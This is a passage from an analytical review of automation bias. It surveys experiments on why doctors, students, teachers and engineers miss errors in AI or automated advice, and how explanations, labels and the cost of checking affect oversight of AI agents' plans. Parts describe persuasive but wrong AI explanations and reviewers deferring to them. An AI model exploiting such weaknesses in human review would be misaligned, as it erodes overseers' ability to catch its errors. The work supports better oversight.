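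The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The scores average all six cases, but the groups received different advice on only three. If they did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice the average. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial has the same limitation as the mammography study.

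In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked alone, and others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points, and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance.

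The formats also seemed to affect how often the radiologists repeated the model's mistakes. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, about 30% of radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong answer, a rate similar to that of radiologists who saw only a diagnosis. Among those who saw the list of five diagnoses, 63% to 80% gave the wrong diagnosis at the top of the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes people less likely to think of others. If so, the list of alternatives in an agent's plan could do some harm, even though it seems to help reviewers check the plan.

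The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the model did not make the same mistakes in every format. It was wrong on seven of the 20 cases when it produced a list and on four when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists had different errors to catch. Spitzer and colleagues also counted any match with the model's diagnosis as following it, although a radiologist working alone might have been misled by the same scan. The comparison with the unadvised group therefore shows that the advice helped overall, but not how many errors it caused.

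Other evidence suggests that experienced doctors can resist bad advice from a language model. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a study of skin diseases in which non-experts deferred to wrong advice while clinicians caught the errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia DBMI) reports the same pattern. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, but physicians' accuracy held steady even when the bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Resistance to bad advice increased with clinical experience.

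Experience also protected the radiologists in the mammography study, but much less, since the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Doctors may resist bad advice when they can recognise the right answer themselves, and their job title may matter less than how hard they find the case. None of these studies tested that directly. The prescribing results fit it only partly, because the medical students missed far more prescribing errors with incorrect alerts than with no alerts, even though they could consult a reference work.

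Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when physicians have access to a model, without any planted errors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources, a difference that was not significant. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with access either did not get its best answers or did not accept them. Encouraging such doctors to be more sceptical might prevent some errors but also make them miss correct diagnoses.

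### What carries over to design work

The researchers could count errors because they had settled the right answers in advance, such as whether a gauge was in its red zone. Lyell and colleagues also removed doubtful cases, choosing errors that no doctor should ever accept and other medicines that were clearly safe. Design reviews have many doubtful cases, such as a six-week schedule that looks tight but isn't clearly wrong.

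Participants in the two experiments with unaided baselines also had evidence they could trust over the aid, namely the gauges and the reference work. The engineer reviewing the five-minute cache in the booking service has similar evidence in the brief. The prescribing experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to that error, and its results are discouraging.

The missing time for moving old bookings is harder to check for. The medical students had to judge each medicine on a list that came from the patient's case and stayed the same whether or not the software gave an alert. In the booking plan, the agent writes both the task list and the risk list. The engineer has to think of a task that appears on neither, perhaps after reading the old code, and no display will warn them that it is missing. This could make omission errors more common in design than in the older experiments, though they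 might also be common without an agent, since engineers forget things in their own plans.

Engineers could benefit from having more time than the participants in these experiments. A gauge in Skitka's experiment returned to normal after ten seconds if a student did nothing, and the physicians in Pakistan had about twelve minutes for each case. An engineer can usually take a day to review a plan, ask a colleague or run another trial. But a plan contains many more decisions than a prescription, and the engineer may not spend the extra time reviewing them.

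The aids in these experiments also failed often. Skitka's panel failed on 12% of events, the mammography suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the prescribing alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them. Serious flaws in a good agent's plans may be much rarer. If reviewers miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, as people do with targets in visual search, these experiments understate the share that reviewers would miss.

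For the choice between two workable kinds of database, the experiments have no counterpart at all.

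## Why do reviewers miss errors that the evidence in front of them shows?

Some reviewers never open the evidence that would show them an error. Others open it but don't absorb it, and a few understand it but follow the machine's recommendation anyway. To tell these groups apart, researchers need a record of what reviewers looked at and some idea of what they understood.

### Three routes to the same mistake

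Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, collected this information in two experiments. In the first, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm signalled a fault, the student had to identify it and order the right repair. Each reading needed to identify the fault stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then showed for ten seconds. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

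Fourteen students worked without an aid throughout. Three other groups of 14 had an aid for the middle three of five 40-minute blocks. One group's aid only diagnosed faults, another's also listed actions to take, and the most automated aid also carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and got the nineteenth wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis.

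The wrong diagnosis misled 6 of the 14 students who got only a diagnosis, 7 of the 14 who also got a list of actions, and 5 of the 14 who had the most automated aid. The differences between these three groups could easily be due to chance. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Skipped checks explain fewer than half of these errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

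The 11 students might have failed to take in the readings, or they might have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway. To find out, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students and the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. Eleven of these students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything they needed to, and four had opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly. Only one could describe the contradiction, and he gave no clear reason for following the aid.

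Manzey and colleagues call what those four students did "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. They may not have taken in the number, or they may have read it and then remembered what they expected, like the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. In either case, they checked the flow but did not use the result. Poor memory alone is unlikely to explain this, because only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble recalling what they had checked. The experiment shows that the three routes exist, but 11 errors are too few to show how common each one is.

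The second experiment also tested how people respond to an aid's successes and failures. Of the 44 students who saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session, 2 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Whether the aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses just before the final one made no detectable difference. In the longer sessions, an early failure sharply reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even after it recovered, these students still opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not seen a failure.

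One failure therefore had a larger effect on behaviour than a long run of successes, but it's less clear how long the effect lasts. After 5 correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students who had seen an early failure made the error, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were 2 and 3. The groups are too small to show whether the effect was fading. The longest session also lasted only two hours, whereas an engineer may use the same agent for months.

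### Where the attention goes

Two years before these results, Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* had proposed a model in which complacency and most automation bias arise because people shift their attention away from whatever the machine is handling. This shift does no visible harm until the machine fails. How far attention shifts depends on factors such as the person's attitude to technology, the workload and the machine's reliability.

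The model also has two feedback loops. Each time the machine is right, the person trusts it a little more and learns that checking less has no bad consequences. A failure has the opposite effect. Failures had the stronger effect in the space capsule experiment. But a good machine rarely fails, so its users mostly learn to check less.

Competing tasks draw attention away from monitoring when neglecting them has more immediate consequences. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, the symbol drifted off its target as soon as a student stopped steering, whereas neglecting the gauges had no effect until the panel failed. Someone with too little attention for both will naturally give more of it to steering. The review describes experiments in which people detected an automated system's failures well when that was their only task, but missed many more when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

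Expertise doesn't remove this pressure. Experts know better what to look for, but their attention is still limited, and they have often spent many more hours with equipment that worked. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) notes that in Mosier and colleagues' study of professional pilots, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

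Practice doesn't remove it either, because people who practice with a reliable machine mostly see it be right. Over the three blocks with an aid, the students in the space capsule experiment opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings, though they still opened about 93.5% of the essential ones. This made their checks more efficient, but it would also make people less likely to come across a problem they weren't looking for, such as the missing time for moving old bookings in the booking service plan.

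Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading medical images or heart traces. Parasuraman and Manzey's model can accommodate this finding because it allows for attention lapses caused by something other than competing tasks, such as too much trust. But the more causes the model allows, the less it predicts about who will miss an error and when.

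### What a check is worth

Checking less can also be a sensible way to save effort. In economic terms, a check pays when

p × s × L > c

where p is the chance that the plan has a flaw, s is the chance that a check finds the flaw, L is the loss if the flaw goes through, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a check costs $60 of an engineer's time and finds 70% of flaws, and each flaw that gets through costs the company $2,000. If 10% of plans are flawed, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.7 × $2,000, or $140, so the engineer should make it. If the agent improves until only 1% of plans are flawed, the same check saves an average of $14, and the engineer should skip it. The check breaks even when about 4.3% of plans are flawed. The table shows what happens over 100 plans if the engineer always makes the cheaper choice.

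| Flawed plans | Value of one check | Cheaper choice | Flawed plans approved | Total cost of flaws and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $140 | Check | 3 | $12,000 |
| 4% | $56 | Skip | 4 | $8,000 |
| 1% | $14 | Skip | 1 | $2,000 |

When the share of the agent's plans that are flawed falls from 10% to 4%, the engineer's catch rate drops from 70% to zero, so the company builds more flawed plans than before. It still saves $4,000, because it no longer pays for checks. A lower catch rate therefore doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake.

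*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives similar thresholds and adds the option of ignoring the AI. Ignoring the AI is best when it is very unreliable, and trusting it is best when it is very reliable. Verifying its output is best only in between, and only if verification doesn't take too much effort.

The terms of the inequality also affect one another, because flaws can be harder to catch when they are rare. In the example, when 5% of plans are flawed and a check has a 70% chance of finding a flaw, the check is worth $70, just enough to justify its cost. If rarity lowers that chance to 50%, the check is worth only $50, which is less than it costs.

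The person who does the check may not be the one who suffers the loss. If a flawed plan costs the company $2,000 but the engineer feels only a tenth of that, a check worth $140 to the company is worth $14 to the engineer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes shallow review as a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who intends to be careful. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that keeping supervisors vigilant requires more pay as an AI system becomes more accurate.

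How often people accept an AI's wrong suggestions depends partly on how hard the suggestions are to check and how much a correct answer earns. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's route was highlighted on the maze, where they could see it cross a wall. A written list of turns, which was harder to check, did not have this effect. In easy mazes, highlighting the route made no difference. In another experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward for each correct answer was raised from 1 cent to 50 cents. When the highlighting changed colour after the route crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted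 a wrong exit.

The students in the space capsule experiment showed the same pattern, but more weakly. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when verifying a diagnosis took two readings, and 91.1% when they also had to test the system by intervening in it. These results show that people check more when checking takes less effort or is better rewarded, but not that they check the right amount.

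A reviewer needs a fair idea of how often the agent is wrong to judge how much to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI model reviewed financial briefs drafted by AI, 30% of which contained an error. When the researchers told the model that the error rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and the rate of errors getting through rose from zero to 22.5%. The test is not direct evidence about people, because the reviewer was a machine, but it shows that a reviewer who otherwise checks sensibly can miss many errors after underestimating how common they are.

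### Is a skipped check a bias?

Jovchevski and colleagues judge automation bias by how a person treats contrary evidence. This is their answer to why skipping a check can be called a bias even when its benefits outweigh its harms. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence within reach, which the researchers regard as a form of negligence. In strong automation bias, people attend to the contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway, which the researchers call deference.

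They make an exception for evidence that is available only in theory. If the workload or the design of the system makes checking take unreasonable time or effort, a person who doesn't check is not biased. A high c can excuse a skipped check. But what is reasonable depends on the reviewer's role and on what other people stand to lose. By this standard, an engineer who approves the five-minute cache without opening the brief is negligent if the brief was easy to consult, even if the engineer had little to gain from reading it.

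The best reply is that a duty to check must also have a limit. If L already includes everything that other people could lose and the check still isn't worth the time it takes, insisting on it would keep the engineer from spending that time on a more dangerous part of the plan. On this view, skipping a check is a mistake only if the reviewer leaves out other people's losses or misjudges one of the terms, for example by believing that the agent errs less often than it does.

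The reply seems right for ordinary design decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues focus mainly on high-stakes decisions, where the two views usually lead to the same action. If a flaw would cost $200,000 instead of $2,000, a check is worth $1,400 even when only 1% of plans are flawed. The views still differ on what the reviewer owes to the people affected. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that when a decision could gravely harm someone, the person responsible must be able to justify it by the facts of the case, and that "the system is usually right" is not enough.

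The economic defence of skipping checks also works badly for people who look at the evidence but miss what it shows. The 11 students who opened every reading in the first space capsule experiment had already done most of the work of checking, and ignoring the result saved them at most a few seconds of thought. People also don't always decide to skip a check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI agents described adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, but some lapses went unnoticed at the time. One participant said that finding a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

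Strong automation bias raises a different objection, which is that someone who sees contrary evidence may be right to defer to a machine they know is usually the better judge. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that people trust a machine too much when they trust it beyond what it can do, however unsure they are of their own judgement. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. A scoring system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include few people with this kind of income, but defers to it because its general record is good. The officer does seem biased, because he ignores a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

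Jovchevski and colleagues' evidence from experts is less convincing. They cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias. But even someone who defers only to a better judge will sometimes give up a correct answer, so a bad outcome doesn't show that the deference was unreasonable. The split between 29 and 38 could also be due to chance. The experts seem to have gained little by deferring, but this doesn't show that they trusted the AI far too much.

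### Explanations that argue for the answer

An AI agent usually gives reasons for its proposals. These reasons can make a proposal easier to check, as the highlighted route did in the maze, which lowers c in the inequality. They can also make it only more convincing, which lowers the reviewer's estimate of p without improving the proposal.

Explanations from language models often persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. With an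 explanation, people were also more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Some responses gave an answer and, in the same paragraph, an explanation that contradicted it. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, but they occurred on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

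An explanation can also lead people to give less weight to information that the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide which job candidates to hire. In the second half of the experiment, participants knew each candidate's education, experience and personality fit, and knew that the AI could not see personality fit. They made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The final decision matched the recommendation 77.3% of the time for participants who saw only the recommendation, 81.3% for those who also saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% for those who saw extensive reasoning.

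Knowing the personality scores improved participants' accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw none of the AI's reasoning, 16.2 points when they saw the short version and 15.0 when they saw the long one. Part of that difference may arise because the reasoning had helped slightly when participants had no more information than the AI, so those who saw it started from a higher baseline. An engineer who knows something about the staff that isn't in the brief is in a similar position, and might give that knowledge too little weight after reading the agent's reasons.

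The type of explanation also matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed AI answers to five groups of 25 high school graduates. The answers were to science and mathematics problems that most of the participants could not solve themselves, and half of them were wrong. The table gives the share of answers they accepted and d′, which measures how well they told wrong answers from right ones. The figures for wrong answers and d′ are calculated from the published results.

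| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't clearly support this. People who saw the full reasoning were right as often overall (60.4%) as people who saw the arguments, and their d′, a measure of that ability, was about the same. The arguments seem mainly to have made people more willing to object, which helps when accepting a wrong answer would be harmful. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

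These three experiments varied what people saw alongside an answer, but none compared fluent and clumsy versions of the same content, so they can't show how much of the persuasion comes from fluent writing. Chen and colleagues did find that longer reasoning was no more persuasive than a short version.

Reviewers are particularly likely to miss what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people judged chains of reasoning with planted flaws. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, and removing a step had little effect on their agreement or their trust. The paper suggests that people assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. An engineer reading the booking schedule could likewise assume that the agent had allowed time somewhere in the six weeks for moving the old bookings.

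## Does it matter that the agent advises, and that it is a machine?

A colleague's recommendation or an incomplete dashboard can also mislead a reviewer. An advisory agent differs from the dashboard in recommending a decision, and from the colleague in being a machine. Either difference could make reviewers miss errors, and different experiments test each one.

### From information to decisions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the standard way of separating informing from recommending. The model has four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over each stage to a different degree. At the third stage, for example, it might list several options, or pick one and go ahead unless somebody objects.

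For the booking service, looking up hosting prices belongs to the first stage, and working out how many people will use the service at nine in the morning belongs to the second. An advisory agent covers the first three stages but not the fourth.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the idea that the more a machine takes over, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They compared the rankings using Kendall's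 tau, which is +1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in and where it is heading. People with more automation tended to have less situation awareness and to do worse when they had to take over.

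Six of the experiments compared machines that only supplied or analysed information with machines that also chose an action. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance by hand after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable once the machine chooses for them, perhaps because choosing an action themselves keeps them familiar with the situation. If they are right, the loss begins when a machine goes from informing people to recommending an action.

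The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The published results imply that it comes from only two of the six experiments, one of them the space capsule study by Manzey and colleagues. Tau also measures how consistently performance fell, not how far. More importantly, the figure measures performance without the machine, whereas a reviewer has to catch the machine's errors while it is still giving advice. In the space capsule study, the wrong diagnosis misled about as many students when the aid only diagnosed faults as when it also recommended actions. The meta-analysis has no separate figure for errors of this kind, because it counts them as signs of poor situation awareness and combines them with other measures.

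People also seem to miss more errors when a machine only draws their attention to something. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* distinguishes an attention signal, such as "Something's wrong, take a look", from an action signal, such as a specific diagnosis and treatment. The alerts in the prescribing experiment were closer to attention signals, and the medical students still missed far more unsafe medicines when the software failed to flag them than when they worked without alerts. A recommendation may add to this effect, but the meta-analysis can't show by how much.

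It's also unclear how well the lumberjack effect applies to skilled work. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse.

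Wickens and colleagues reply that the fault in this experiment was a valve that failed to close, while the computer that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. This objection seems strong, since good guidance could well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and nobody tested whether the crews would have noticed bad guidance. Wickens and colleagues also point out that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. They accept that the effect's relevance to complex real work is still an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally that experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they consider such systems essentially unpredictable.

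### The same advice from a person or a machine

Algorithm aversion is distrust of advice because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation is a greater willingness to follow advice from an algorithm than from a person. Aversion should help reviewers catch an agent's errors but also make them reject more of its sound proposals. Appreciation should make them miss more errors but reject fewer sound proposals.

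Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested for both effects in doctors. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each doctor received wrong advice on two of the eight cases.

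Both groups of doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, but the label did not significantly affect their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, yet they relied on it just as much. Reviewers' stated opinions of an agent may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check its work. Each doctor received wrong advice on two cases, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both. Some would have made these mistakes anyway, but the experiment can't show how many because every doctor received advice. With only two misleading cases per doctor, it could also have missed a modest effect of the label.

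*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that it mattered whether a proposal was attributed to an AI system or a colleague, but only for one kind of error. In a preregistered experiment (one with a plan filed in advance), 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some were told that the grade came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI system. In one version of the exercise, four of the five answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. In the other, only one answer was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The teachers received a list showing which answers were right, then gave their own grade.

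The teachers corrected an overly harsh grade less if they thought an AI system, rather than a colleague, had proposed it. Their grades were on average 1.59 points away from the fair grade when they thought the proposal came from an AI system and 1.39 points away when they thought it came from a colleague, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, which gives their headline figure of a 22% larger gap.

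When the proposal was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error is wide enough to include a label effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient proposals.

The list of right and wrong answers showed the teachers the error, so the experiment measured how willing they were to overrule a grade, not how well they could spot a bad one. Every proposed grade was wrong, so the results can't show whether teachers would also have accepted more of the AI's correct grades.

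In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the result to people reading strictness in an AI as competence. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers' answers about the grader's ability could statistically account for 73% of the label's effect, but they asked only after the teachers had given their own grades. The teachers also rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the grade was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because it seemed more competent.

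Monash Business School also reports that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI grade. The label had a clear effect in each of these groups but not in their counterparts. However, Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the estimates overlap, so the groups may not differ. The same caution applies to humanities teachers, who also deferred more. If that difference is real, it could matter for design review, which also requires judgement, but even the humanities teachers in this exercise had a list of right and wrong answers.

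The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. The AI label shifted the teachers' grades by 0.2 to 0.3 points when the proposed grade was 3 points too low, and an effect of that size would have been hard to detect in the doctors. In both experiments, people made many errors even when they thought the advice came from a person. When the harsh grade carried a colleague's name, the average gap was still nearly half of the original 3-point error.

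### Too much weight and too little

Other research on advice has found that people give algorithms too much weight in some cases and too little in others. One common measure of weight is how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an engineer thinks that the booking service will take six weeks to build, the agent says ten, and the engineer settles on seven. The agent's advice has a weight of 1/4. Whether this is too low depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is

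s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ is the typical size of the engineer's errors and s₂ is the typical size of the agent's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 1/2. If the agent's errors are typically half as large, it is 0.8.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although more information about the patient's context did.

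That second mistake can make people overconfident when the AI agrees with them. Suppose the engineer thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that a five-minute cache is acceptable. If the engineer treats the agent's approval as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 9 to 1. But if both have misread the same line of the brief, the odds should stay close to 3 to 1.

The same person can also give advice too much weight at some times and too little at others. An engineer who moves 40% of the way towards each of the agent's estimates will move too little when the agent is right and too far when it is badly wrong. Telling this engineer to trust the agent either more or less would reduce one error and increase the other.

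It isn't settled whether people generally treat machine advisers differently from human ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reviews evidence for both aversion to machine advice and appreciation of it, and cites a study by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts with the same error rate. If design reviewers do the same, they may scrutinise an agent more than a colleague after the same visible mistake, and reject more of its sound proposals.

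People often give too little weight to other people's advice as well, and Gaube and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to favour their own judgement when they have the choice. The doctors in their experiment saw the advice before they had reached a diagnosis, so they had no judgement of their own to defend. Whether a reviewer forms a view before seeing the advice may matter more than who gives it.

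### The final say

When an agent only advises, the reviewer can refuse its proposal. This might make reviewers check more carefully, because the decision is theirs. Or it might have little effect on the outcome and mainly determine who is blamed when a bad plan goes ahead.

Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared two degrees of automation in a simulated weapons task. In one, the computer found and identified the target, but the person acting as pilot controlled the weapon's release. In the other, the computer did the whole task. People who controlled the release responded faster in a monitoring task.

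This result doesn't show that having the final say helps people catch bad advice, because people can respond faster in a monitoring task without noticing that the computer has picked the wrong target. And added accountability had no significant effect on errors among the professional pilots.

In several other experiments, people with full authority accepted wrong advice. The doctors made the final diagnosis, the teachers could give any grade they liked, and the students with the most automated aid in the space capsule study had to confirm each repair. Having the final say is therefore not enough to prevent errors, though people might have checked even less without it.

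Reviewers may also feel that they share responsibility with the machine. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, teachers' ratings of the grader's responsibility could statistically account for 47% of the label's effect on harsh grades. The researchers take this to mean that teachers let harsh grades stand when they saw the AI as accountable for them. But the teachers rated responsibility only after they had graded, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

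Authority may help when using it takes some involvement, which would reconcile the evidence. The person controlling the weapon had something to do at the end of the task, and might have stayed alert to do it. An engineer who approves a plan only has to click a button. To test this, researchers would have to give everyone the same recommendations and vary only whether they can refuse them, and none of these experiments did so.

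Giving people the final say can have consequences even if it does not change how they check. If managers take an engineer's signature on each plan as proof of careful review and cut back on testing, more errors could get through than if nobody had signed.

### Advice or machine?

Most of the loss in error detection seems to come from the advice itself, and a smaller and less certain part from the belief that a machine gave it. In the cockpit and prescribing experiments, people with fallible aids missed many more of the problems the aids failed to flag than people without aids did. When the advice stayed the same and only the label changed, the doctors' accuracy did not differ significantly, and the teachers' grades moved by at most 0.3 points, for advice that erred in one direction. These experiments used different tasks and kinds of people, so comparing them can't show exactly how much each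 factor contributes. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the recommendation and how much from the information that a machine selects or leaves out.

Changing a label also can't capture other differences between an agent and a colleague, such as the agent's ability to produce ten detailed plans overnight. These differences might cause reviewers to miss more errors in an agent's plans even if they trust it no more than they would trust a person.

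## How often do people catch AI errors when the right answer is known?

In most of the 2026 studies that used questions with known answers, people caught between a fifth and a half of the AI's errors. The rates vary partly because the studies tested different kinds of errors, including wrong facts, wrong scores for teaching videos, and bugs in code that had passed its tests. Several of the studies gave every participant the AI's output, so they can show how many errors people missed but not whether the AI's advice caused them to miss those errors.

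### Panels with a model's help

Shi and colleagues ran the largest study with an unaided group, collecting 35,613 judgements on questions from eight datasets. For example, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, and which statements about a culture were true. The table shows how often panels of three raters were right when the model's own answer was right and when it was wrong. The right-hand column is calculated from the published results.

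| | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| No help (compared with Sonnet) | 36.7% | 76% |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 20.6% | 84% |
| No help (compared with Gemini) | 36.2% | 78% |
| Gemini's subtasks | 21.8% | 89% |

When the model was right, panels' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and by 11.5 with Gemini's. Sonnet got about 35 of every 100 questions wrong. Panels answered 13 of those correctly without its help and 7 with it. Of the 65 or so that Sonnet got right, panels answered 50 correctly without help and 55 with it, so Sonnet's help left the total number of correct answers almost unchanged.

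Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, and the groups also differed in size. Only 11 people worked on the household robot plans without help, while 21 saw Sonnet's answers and 43 had Gemini's subtasks. A few unusually careful people among the 11 could account for part of the gap.

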